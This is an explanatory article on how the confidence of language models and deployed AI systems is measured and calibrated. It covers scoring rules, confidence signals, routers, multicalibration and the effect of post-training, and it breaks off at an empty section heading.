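# Calibration of Deployed AI Systems and of the Models Inside Them

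## What is calibration, and how is it measured?

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which they forecast an 80% chance of rain. The same standard applies to language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. If a model answers a thousand questions with 80% confidence and about 800 of the answers are right, a reader can rely on the 80% figure when deciding which answers to check.

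Researchers usually measure calibration on the model alone, but people use systems, which combine a model with the prompts, sampling settings, document search, tools and control programs that shape what reaches the user. A system may be less well calibrated than the model inside it, and it is not obvious how to define calibration for a whole system.

For a program that gives a prediction $\hat{Y}$ with confidence $\hat{P}$, where the truth is $Y$, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

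$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A model is calibrated if, among all the predictions it makes with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so a single prediction cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. It is also separate from accuracy. Guo and colleagues compared a small image classifier from 1998 with a 110-layer network from 2016 on the same images. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older one's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

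### Scores for calibration and discrimination

Researchers cannot check the condition at every value of $p$ with a finite set of answers, because most exact values appear once or never. Instead, they usually sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

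Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence.

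Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence, of which seven are right, and ten at 60%, of which six are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first bin and 0 in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

Now suppose the model reports 65% for all twenty. Thirteen of the twenty are right, which is exactly 65%, and the ECE falls to zero. The report has become useless for deciding which answers to check, since every answer carries the same number. What it has lost is discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of that is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

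$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p^{+} > p^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p^{+} = p^{-})$$

A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The original report has 13 right answers and 7 wrong ones, which make 91 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 28 pairs and ties in 45. Counting each tie as half gives (28 + 22.5) / 91, or about 0.55. That is weak, but higher than the 0.5 for giving every answer 65% confidence.

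A third measure, the Brier score, is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. The table shows all three measures for the two reports above and for a third, in which the 90% is corrected to 70% and nothing else changes.

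| Confidence reported | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for ten answers, 60% for ten | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.2450 |
| 65% for all twenty | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2275 |
| 70% for ten answers, 60% for ten | 0 | 0.55 | 0.2250 |

The corrected report has the best Brier score, followed by the flat 65% and then the original. Overconfidence worsened the original's score by 0.02 (half the answers, times the squared gap of 0.2), while its slight ability to tell the two groups apart improved the score by only 0.0025. The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, so a good score alone does not show which of them produced it.

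Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn about the same loophole in ECE, that a model can approach zero just by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The Brier score closes this loophole in one sense, since only the true probabilities minimize the score on average. They also call AUROC less useful for deployment because it depends only on the order of the confidence numbers, not their values. That seems too harsh, since a company that sends the least confident tenth of its answers to a human reviewer needs only the order. The table's first and last rows have the same AUROC, which is why a correction fitted afterwards can repair calibration without improving discrimination.

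ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, therefore report overconfidence separately, as mean confidence minus accuracy. They asked eleven models, released in 2024 and 2025, for their confidence on six sets of questions. The models' mean confidence was 88%, and their accuracy was 79%. That nine-point gap combines overconfidence on some sets with underconfidence on others. Nearly all the models were underconfident on school science questions and reading comprehension. In another test, the models guessed a person's age at death and gave the chance that the guess was close. When "close" meant within a year, they put the chance at 34.2%, but the true figure from life tables was 9.6%. A single number for a model therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard questions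 in the test.

Binning details also vary between papers, and a small sample makes ECE noisy. The choice of confidence signal can matter far more. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared two ways of reading a model's confidence in the same answers. Switching ECE estimators changed the gap between the two by .005 to .027, while changing the text before the answer when reading one of the signals changed it by .287.

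All of these scores require only a confidence for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer was right. Most benchmarks already supply both or could easily do so. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found dozens of capability and safety results and no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

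A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the $T$ tokens that make up an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$P(\text{answer}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T$$

Here $q_t$ is the probability of the answer's $t$-th token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is tiny for long answers, so researchers often take its $T$-th root, the geometric mean over the $T$ tokens. Every answer has this token confidence, even if nobody asks the model how confident it is.

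Strictly, however, the probability a model gives an answer is the probability of a particular wording in a particular place. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the probability is split between them. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by listing the options in the prompt and reading the probability of each letter. With free-form answers, the preceding text can also change the probability drastically. Kim and Kang took the answers of five open models on four question sets and varied only the text before each answer. Mean token confidence was .149 when the answers followed the bare question, and .732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a best guess and a probability. AUROC also rose, from .568 to .757, so the original prompt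 changed the ranking of the answers as well as the level of confidence.

Another approach is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. Kadavath and colleagues put the question and the proposed answer in the prompt, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and used the probability the model gave to "(A)", which they called P(True), as its confidence. This worked better when the prompt also contained solved examples of the same exercise. Without them, the values were poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses much the same method, requesting log-probabilities from the model's interface and converting the one for "True" into a percentage.

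Another way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. Stated confidence, which papers usually call verbalized confidence, is a probability that the model writes out, such as "80%". It requires only the model's text output, but it depends heavily on the prompt. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried a range of prompts on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. On science questions, asking for one guess and its probability gave an ECE of 0.234. Asking for four guesses with a probability each, and keeping the most likely one, gave 0.065. Having the model reason before answering, then state its confidence in a second round, gave 0.323. They also let models choose phrases from "almost certain" down to "almost no chance", and converted these into numbers using a survey of 123 people.

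It is unclear how closely a model's stated confidence is tied to the answer it describes. When Kim and Kang inserted answers they had chosen themselves, stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

Agreement confidence comes from repetition. One asks the same question $n$ times, finds the most common answer $\bar{r}$, and counts. *Mirror-Consistency* (2024) gives the formula as

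$$\text{Agree}(\bar{r}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(\hat{r}_i = \bar{r})$$

where $\hat{r}_i$ is the $i$-th answer and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the two match. If seven samples out of ten give the same answer, the confidence is 70%. Matching ought to go by meaning, since "Washington" and "George Washington" should count together; Tian and colleagues used a second model call to decide.

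Agreement measures how concentrated a model's answers are, so it can be low when the answers are right and high when they are wrong. If a model is asked for a prime number below 100, its samples may all differ and all be right. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) found that as questions admitted more correct answers, models became more accurate but their measured confidence fell. A model can also repeat the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked at OpenAI's gpt-4.1 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and found that when agreement was at least 80%, the answer was wrong 48% of the time (95% interval: 40% to 56%).

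Agreement may nonetheless be the best single signal available. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement and readings of models' internal states, and found that agreement had the best Brier score. Agreement had about twice the resolution of stated confidence (resolution is the part of the Brier score that rewards telling right answers from wrong ones), but required about ten times as much compute. The comparison covered open-weight models on public benchmarks, so it does not rule out the kind of failure that gpt-4.1 showed on GPQA. "The model's confidence" can refer to several quantities, and a calibration result for one does not carry over to another.

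### What a user of a closed system can obtain

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 methods for estimating a model's confidence. Sixteen needed access to the model's internals, such as token probabilities or hidden states, and the other 11 used only its text. People using a leading commercial model can't use most of the 16.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities whenever a model's reasoning mode is on, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The same rule applies to the sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens the distribution from which the model draws its tokens. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets programs written for OpenAI's models call Claude. The interface ignores requests for token probabilities, returns one answer per request, and rejects temperatures below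 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt complained in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that these two models no longer returned the token probabilities that Gemini 2.5 Flash had provided. A reply confirmed this for all the 3.X models and said it was intended.

Stated confidence is still available because it is text, and so is agreement confidence for anyone willing to pay to ask the same question many times. P(True) can be estimated more roughly by asking repeatedly whether the answer is true and counting the share of "true" replies, as Tian and colleagues did when they could not get token probabilities from the models they studied. People using a chat window rarely do any of this and mostly see hedges, refusals and the tone of the reply.

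### How a question passes through a deployed system

When a user types a question into a commercial assistant, the operator's software first wraps it in a prompt with standing instructions and perhaps the earlier conversation. Kim and Kang's figures show how far a change in surrounding text can move token confidence. The model then samples a reply at a temperature the user may never learn. Some systems draw several drafts and return the one that a scoring rule ranks highest, whereas the calibration test may have scored an unselected answer. Many also add results from a web or document search to the prompt, which gives the model information it lacked during the test, and tools such as a code interpreter add their output in the same way. An agent repeats this loop many times, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing the next, until it finishes the task or exhausts its budget. By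 then the outcome depends on dozens of linked steps, and an early mistake can spoil all the later ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) adds that some of the uncertainty comes from noisy tools and changing environments, and cannot be measured by inspecting the model. If a search tool returns last year's price list, for example, the agent can quote the wrong price as confidently as the right one.

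## What does calibration mean for a whole system?

The definition of calibration needs few changes to cover a system. Over the tasks that the system meets in use, it is calibrated if

$$\Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{reported confidence} = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ that it reports.}$$

The probability covers the choice of task and all randomness during the run, such as token sampling, search results and tool failures. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, set nearly the same condition for agents, which is that about a fraction $c$ of runs with a score of $c$ should succeed. They compute the score from token probabilities along the whole trajectory, the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and observations.

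A test of the model alone uses the same formula, but its result may not apply to the deployed system. The system can differ in which answer is judged, what counts as success, what information the confidence is based on, and which population of tasks it handles.

### How a system can differ from the test

In most tests of a bare model, the confidence and the grade belong to the same answer. A system may produce several answers and show the user one. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, studied pairs of models that answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. That makes four answers with four confidence figures, and calibrating each model separately does not say what confidence the final answer deserves. If two models agree, with confidences $c_1$ and $c_2$, and their evidence is independent, multiplying their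 odds gives the odds for the combined confidence $c$:

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{c_1}{1-c_1} \times \frac{c_2}{1-c_2}.$$

A system can be miscalibrated even when each model inside it is calibrated. If two models each give an answer an 80% probability, their odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if one model is only repeating the other, the right figure is still 80%. Elahi and colleagues found that multiplying the odds produced overconfident results in their debates, because models that have read each other's reasoning no longer supply independent evidence. Shrinking the combined log-odds by a constant fitted on separate data improved both ECE and the Brier score without changing the ranking of answers.

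The definition of success can change too. A benchmark may check a short answer against a reference, while a user may want a page of text with no mistakes. The pipeline in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) splits a response into short claims and scores each with a separate verifier. When a single score is needed for the whole response, it takes the mean or the minimum. If a response makes ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the mean and the minimum are both 95%, which is a good forecast of the share of claims that are right. But if errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%.

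Measured calibration also depends on the grader's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether agents had succeeded, and found that it agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time. If a judge misgraded 10% of successes and 10% of failures, a system that succeeded 80% of the time by the experts' standard would score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. A system whose average confidence was 80%, matching its true success rate, would then look six points overconfident.

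Two forecasters can also give different confidence figures for the same question and both be calibrated over many questions, because they have different information. One may know only that a model gets 70% of such questions right, and say 70%. Another may have read the finished answer and checked its sources, and say 95%. More information never raises the best achievable Brier score and may lower it. Zhang and colleagues use this as their theoretical argument for calibrators that read whole trajectories. A calibrator that reads only an agent's last step could miss that the agent picked the wrong tool at the start.

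A model's internal states may contain information about its accuracy that never reaches the user. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that estimates accuracy from these states and steers the model's stated confidence to match. This cut calibration error four- to sevenfold. Before this adjustment, a well-calibrated internal estimate would have been little evidence that the confidence shown to the user was also well calibrated.

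Finally, calibration depends on the population of tasks. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that models trained mainly for English, such as LLaMA3, were calibrated only in English. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. They trained a linear probe, a small model that reads another model's internal activations, to predict how likely OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was to answer a question correctly. A probe trained on grade-school math problems, of which gpt-oss-20b solves 96%, had a mean squared error of 0.03 on new problems of the same kind. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions of which gpt-oss-20b answers 4% correctly, the same probe's error was 0.86, evidently because it kept predicting success. Random guessing scores about 0.30, and the worst possible error is 1.

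### The same 80% after a router

The population can change even if users keep asking the same questions. Many systems contain a router, a program that decides which of several models gets each question.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence in each answer, and 800 of the answers are right. Half of the questions are easy, and the model gets 95% of those right (475). The other half are hard, and it gets 65% of those right (325). The model is calibrated on this set as a whole, even though it gives the same confidence for easy and hard questions.

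Now the operator adds a router that sends the easy questions to a cheaper model, so the original model receives only the 500 hard ones. The original model is unchanged. It still assigns 80% confidence to each of these answers and still gets 325 right, so the answers it gives with 80% confidence are now correct 65% of the time.

If some easy questions still get through, the meaning of the report depends on how many:

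$$\text{accuracy at "80%"} = 0.65 + 0.30 \times (\text{share of easy questions}).$$

The operator could relabel the 80% as 65%, but would have to do it again whenever the router's rule changed. The whole system's calibration also depends on the cheap model. If that model gives 90% confidence on the easy questions and gets 90% of them right, the system has an ECE of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075, and all of the error comes from the hard questions, where a user most needs the confidence figure.

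A router that filters only on reported confidence doesn't cause this problem. If it passed on everything marked below 70%, for example, the remaining figures would be as well calibrated as before, because calibration already holds separately at each level of confidence. The problem arises when the router uses information about the question that the confidence figure leaves out.

### Multicalibration and its price

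Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced a stronger property that survives such filtering. Their concern was fairness. A lender can assign everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average. The figure is calibrated for the community, but unfair to the members who are likely to repay. Multicalibration asks for calibration within every group in a chosen collection $\mathcal{G}$, where the groups may overlap. Apart from an allowance for very small sets, it requires

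$$\bigl|\Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{confidence} = v,\ \text{task in } G) - v\bigr| \le \alpha$$

for every group $G$ in the collection and every reported value $v$, with a small tolerance $\alpha$. If the collection contains "easy questions" and "hard questions", the model in the example fails immediately. It would have to report about 95% for the easy ones and 65% for the hard ones, and those figures would stay right wherever the router sent the rest.

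Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, define the property in a way that fits routers closely: the predictions must stay calibrated after one reweights the cases by each function $g$ in the collection. Let $g(x)$ be the chance that the router passes question $x$ to the model, and let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Among the questions that reach the model and get confidence $v$, the success rate is

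$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[g(x)\,y \mid v]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x) \mid v]}.$$

Exact multicalibration with respect to $g$ means $\mathbb{E}[g(x)(y - v) \mid v] = 0$, so the numerator equals $v$ times the denominator and the success rate is $v$. Ordinary calibration guarantees this only when $g$ is constant at each level of confidence.

The same reasoning extends to changes not caused by a router. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) connected multicalibration to drawing valid conclusions about many target populations from one source of training data. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives a version for covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the chance of success on any given input does not. The guarantee depends on whether the collection contains the reweighting that turns the old population into the new one. It would not cover a case where the operator also rewrote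 the prompt, since that can change the chance of success on each question.

To reach multicalibration, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues start from any set of predictions and look for a group and a confidence level where the prediction and the observed rate differ by more than the tolerance. They correct those predictions and search again until they find no violation. Each correction moves the predictions closer to the true probabilities in squared distance, so the process must end. It also loses almost no accuracy, since they prove that the final squared error is less than $6\alpha$ above that of the best predictor in a comparison class.

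The main drawback of multicalibration is that it needs more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ labelled cases if the number of groups may grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Ordinary calibration takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is 8,000 cases against 400, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. On the same scale, the guarantee for the original 2017 algorithm required about $1/\varepsilon^7$. Ordinary calibration needs fewer cases because a system can use the loophole from the first section, which is to estimate its overall success rate and report it every time.

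With a fixed list of groups, the exponent falls back to 2, because one can estimate a success rate for each combination of memberships. But ten overlapping groups can have up to 1,024 combinations, and each needs its own cases. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) studies a weaker property that generally needs fewer cases. The system must be calibrated overall and have the right average confidence within each group. If a router selected one of the groups, the system's average confidence would still match its accuracy there, but answers given with 90% confidence might be right 80% of the time, and those given with 50% confidence might be right 60% of the time.

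Computation can also be an obstacle, because the running time of the general algorithm grows in proportion to the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a much faster method for large collections of groups would also solve weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance whenever the collection contains a good enough rule. Computer scientists believe this problem is hard in general.

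Somebody also has to choose the groups. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that for nearly any imperfect predictor, one can construct a group on which it is miscalibrated, such as the set of cases it gets wrong. No realistic system can be calibrated for every group. For a system with a router, the natural choice is the groups that the router can tell apart, but if the router is a strong model, those groups may be impossible to list.

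Hansen and colleagues also tested how much multicalibration algorithms help in practice, with more than 45,000 runs on nine datasets of tables, text and images, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. Models that were already calibrated were usually close to multicalibrated too. The algorithms improved some badly calibrated models and some larger vision and language models, but they needed a lot of data and careful tuning, and older methods that fit one correction for everyone sometimes did nearly as well. The largest language models tested had 90 million parameters, which is small by today's standards, and the groups were mostly demographic, whereas a router selects by difficulty, which is about the worst case for a single correction. An operator therefore has good reason to measure calibration on each branch of the router before assuming that the overall figure applies.

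### Response calibration and capability calibration

So far, "95% right" has meant answering 95% of a set of questions correctly. But a language model that samples its answers can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Yang and colleagues therefore separate two properties that are identical for a deterministic program.

Response calibration, the ordinary kind, compares the confidence $p$ in one output with that output's correctness $y$, which is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence may depend on both the question and the answer.

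Capability calibration concerns the question. The model's expected accuracy on question $x$ is

$$\mu(x) = \Pr(\text{an answer sampled for } x \text{ is right}),$$

and the confidence is perfectly capability-calibrated if $p(x) = \mu(x)$. This is a stricter demand than it may look. One prediction cannot normally be calibrated or miscalibrated, but here each question has a success rate of its own, because one can ask it again and again. Reporting the overall accuracy every time no longer works unless every question is equally hard for the model. For a system, $\mu(x)$ becomes the share of complete runs on a task that succeed.

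Yang and colleagues measure capability calibration by the mean squared difference between $p$ and $\mu$, and response calibration by the usual Brier score. They prove that for $N$ questions

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-\mu_i)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_i-y_i)^2\bigr] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Var}(y_i),$$

where the expectation and the variance are over the answers that the model might sample. The proof is short. For a single question, write $p - y$ as $(p - \mu) + (\mu - y)$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because $y$ averages to $\mu$, and what remains is $(p-\mu)^2$ plus the variance of $y$. Since $y$ is 0 or 1, that variance is $\mu(1-\mu)$.

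Suppose the expected accuracy on a question is 0.6 and the reported confidence is also 0.6. The answer is right 60% of the time, with a squared error of 0.16, and wrong 40% of the time, with a squared error of 0.36. The expected response loss is therefore 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The capability loss is 0, and the difference between the two losses, 0.24, is the variance 0.6 × 0.4. The table adds two other ways of reporting confidence on the same question.

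| Confidence reported | Expected response loss | Expected capability loss |
|---|---|---|
| always 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 |
| always 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 1 if the sampled answer is right, 0 if it is wrong | 0 | 0.24 |

In the first two rows the losses differ by the same 0.24, consistent with the theorem. The variance does not depend on the confidence, so both losses give the same average ranking of methods that use only the question. Grading one answer per question only adds noise. Yang and colleagues simulated this for three methods on 21 combinations of model and question set, and in six of them a different method could come out best in a single round of grading. For gpt-oss-20b the chance of that was 12.3% on one set of math problems, 6.0% on another, and below 5% on the remaining five sets.

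The theorem assumes that the confidence is the same whichever answer the model samples, so it does not cover the last row. A perfect checker of finished answers has no response loss, and for that reason it is a bad estimate of capability. The deeper difference between the two properties seems to be that a confidence computed after the model answers can use information that did not exist before.

Measuring expected accuracy takes many samples. Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from three small open models, which still leaves a standard error of up to five percentage points on each question. Grading a single answer was a poor substitute, since the trivia questions that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct got wrong on one attempt had expected accuracies anywhere from 0 to 1. Expected accuracy changed little with sampling temperature.

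### Predicting success over many attempts

The distinction has large effects when a system tries a question more than once. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-\mu)^k.$$

At an expected accuracy of 0.3, this gives 76% for four attempts and 99.7% for sixteen. Yang and colleagues replaced $\mu$ with different confidence figures and compared the predictions with results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems. The table gives the mean squared errors of these predictions. "One graded answer" means a confidence of 1 if a single sampled answer was right and 0 otherwise, which they treat as perfect response calibration. The probe saw only the question.

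| Model | Confidence used | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | one graded answer | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.066 | 0.080 |
| | probe | 0.037 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | one graded answer | 0.054 | 0.088 | 0.125 | 0.154 |
| | probe | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| gpt-oss-20b | one graded answer | 0.024 | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.044 |
| | probe | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

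The measured expected accuracy did best, with errors of at most 0.0005 even at 64 attempts. This is nearly guaranteed, because the formula computes pass@k from expected accuracy. The graded answer's errors grow with $k$, which also follows from the setup. If the one sampled answer to a question with expected accuracy 0.3 is wrong, the formula predicts failure at every $k$, while the true chance of success climbs toward 1. The experiment shows the effect of putting the wrong quantity into the formula, but it doesn't test a more moderate response confidence, such as 40% for a doubtful answer.

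The probe's results are more informative because a real system could use the probe. It did much less well on AIME, a harder set of competition problems. For Qwen3-8B, its error was larger than the graded answer's at 1, 4 and 16 attempts, and smaller only at 64 (0.30 against 0.42).

### What a user, a router and a budget planner need

A user reading an answer needs response calibration because they want to know whether that particular answer is right. The model's usual accuracy on such questions doesn't help them if the search tool has just returned the wrong document, so the confidence should describe the final output, after any selection, retrieval and tool use. Before handing over a task, the same user wants to know whether the system is capable of doing it, and an agent's forecast of its own success is an attempt to answer that question.

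A router normally needs capability calibration for each model it can choose from. If it has to wait for the cheap model to finish an answer before it can judge the question, the system has already spent the time and money that the router was meant to save. Some systems accept this and let the cheap model answer every question, then pass the doubtful cases to another model. They need response calibration to decide which cases to pass on.

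Whether a router can get good estimates in advance depends on the model. Yang and colleagues' probes take less compute than generating one token, but they require access to the model's internals and can fail on unfamiliar questions, as in the SimpleQA example. Yang and colleagues also asked the models how likely they were to answer correctly. This worked well for gpt-oss-20b, but Qwen3-8B's stated probabilities on SimpleQA had a mean squared error of 0.47, worse than the 0.31 expected from random numbers.

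A budget planner decides how many attempts each question gets, and also needs capability calibration. If a question has had $k$ attempts, one more raises the chance of solving it by

$$\mu(1-\mu)^k.$$

The planner can give each new attempt to the question where this gain is largest. Suppose it has six attempts for three questions with expected accuracies of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02. Two attempts each would solve 1.54 questions on average. The greedy rule gives two attempts to the first question, four to the second and none to the third, and solves 1.75 on average. The planner could not find this plan from the ranking of the questions alone, because the gains depend on the actual probabilities.

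When Yang and colleagues applied this rule to gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the probe beat an equal split at every budget they tried. Stated confidence did about as well as the probe, so a planner could apply the rule through an interface that returns only text. But the formula counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, and a user benefits only if the system can tell which attempt that was.

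## How well calibrated is a base model, and what does post-training change?

Commercial assistants begin as base models, which developers train only to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to requests. Preference training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people or other models prefer. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Base models are surprisingly well calibrated, and most of this later training makes their calibration worse, though it doesn't have to.

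Some of the early evidence comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who in 2022 tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest models' probabilities for the letters closely matched how often those letters were right, even on logic puzzles that were hard for the models. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. But it became much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

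### Why next-token training produces calibration

These models were trained to lower the log loss, not to be calibrated. The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that came next. Correcting a systematic gap between confidence and accuracy would be an easy way to lower it further.

Suppose that on some set of questions a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70%, and the favourite is right 60% of the time. Counting only the choice between the favourite and everything else, the average loss is

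$$-(0.6 \ln 0.7 + 0.4 \ln 0.3) \approx 0.696.$$

If the model gave the favourite 60% instead, the loss would fall to about 0.673. The model could achieve this reduction without learning anything new about the world, by lowering its 70% predictions to 60%.

The correction is simple with lettered options because the favourite is a single token, but a free-form answer can be worded in thousands of ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to the meaning of an answer in four steps.

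They first group outputs by meaning. A function $B$ sorts every text that the model might write into classes, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" fall into one class and "Rome" into another. If $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability of writing text $z$ after question $x$, the probability of class $k$ is

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

The model's confidence $c$ is the probability of its most likely class, and the model counts as right if that class contains the true answer. This is agreement confidence with unlimited samples. Nakkiran and colleagues estimate it from 50 samples.

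Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of a certain kind lowers its expected loss, a property they call local loss optimality. Each adjustment multiplies the probability of every text in the largest class by $e^{\tau(c)}$, where $c$ is the model's confidence, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The function $\tau$ can assign any number between −1 and 1 to each level of confidence. For example, if $\tau$ is negative at 70% and zero elsewhere, the adjustment lowers the model's confidence only where that confidence is 70%.

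The reason is fairly short. Let $y$ be 1 if the largest class is right and 0 if it is wrong. A small adjustment of size $\varepsilon$ changes the expected loss by about

$$\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[\tau(c)\,(c - y)].$$

If accuracy differs from $c$ at some level of confidence, choosing the right sign for $\tau$ there lowers the loss. If accuracy equals $c$ at every level, the expression is zero for every $\tau$, and larger adjustments don't help because the loss is convex in their size.

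The third step is the assumption that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues prove only a weaker version of it. The full assumption is plausible because developers of language models watch the loss on text held out from training and stop before it rises. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is also why language models differ from the overconfident image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied. Developers of classifiers care about the error rate, so they often keep training after the loss on new images has begun to rise.

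That leaves the question of which adjustments are easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris-type answers less likely, it has to start by changing the probabilities of the first token. The adjusted probability of each next token $z_i$ works out to be proportional to

$$p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \times \bigl[1 + (e^{\tau(c)} - 1)\,g_i\bigr],$$

where $g_i$ is the chance, once the model has written that token, that the finished answer will land in the largest class. The model therefore needs an estimate of where its answer is heading at every point, including before it starts. It doesn't need to know the right answer, only which answers it is likely to give. That is easy for "What is the capital of France?" and hard for a long math problem, where the model finds its answer only by working through the steps.

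Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that a base model should be calibrated on the kinds of text it was trained on whenever it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. Researchers can check this condition without knowing the right answers.

### Testing the predictions

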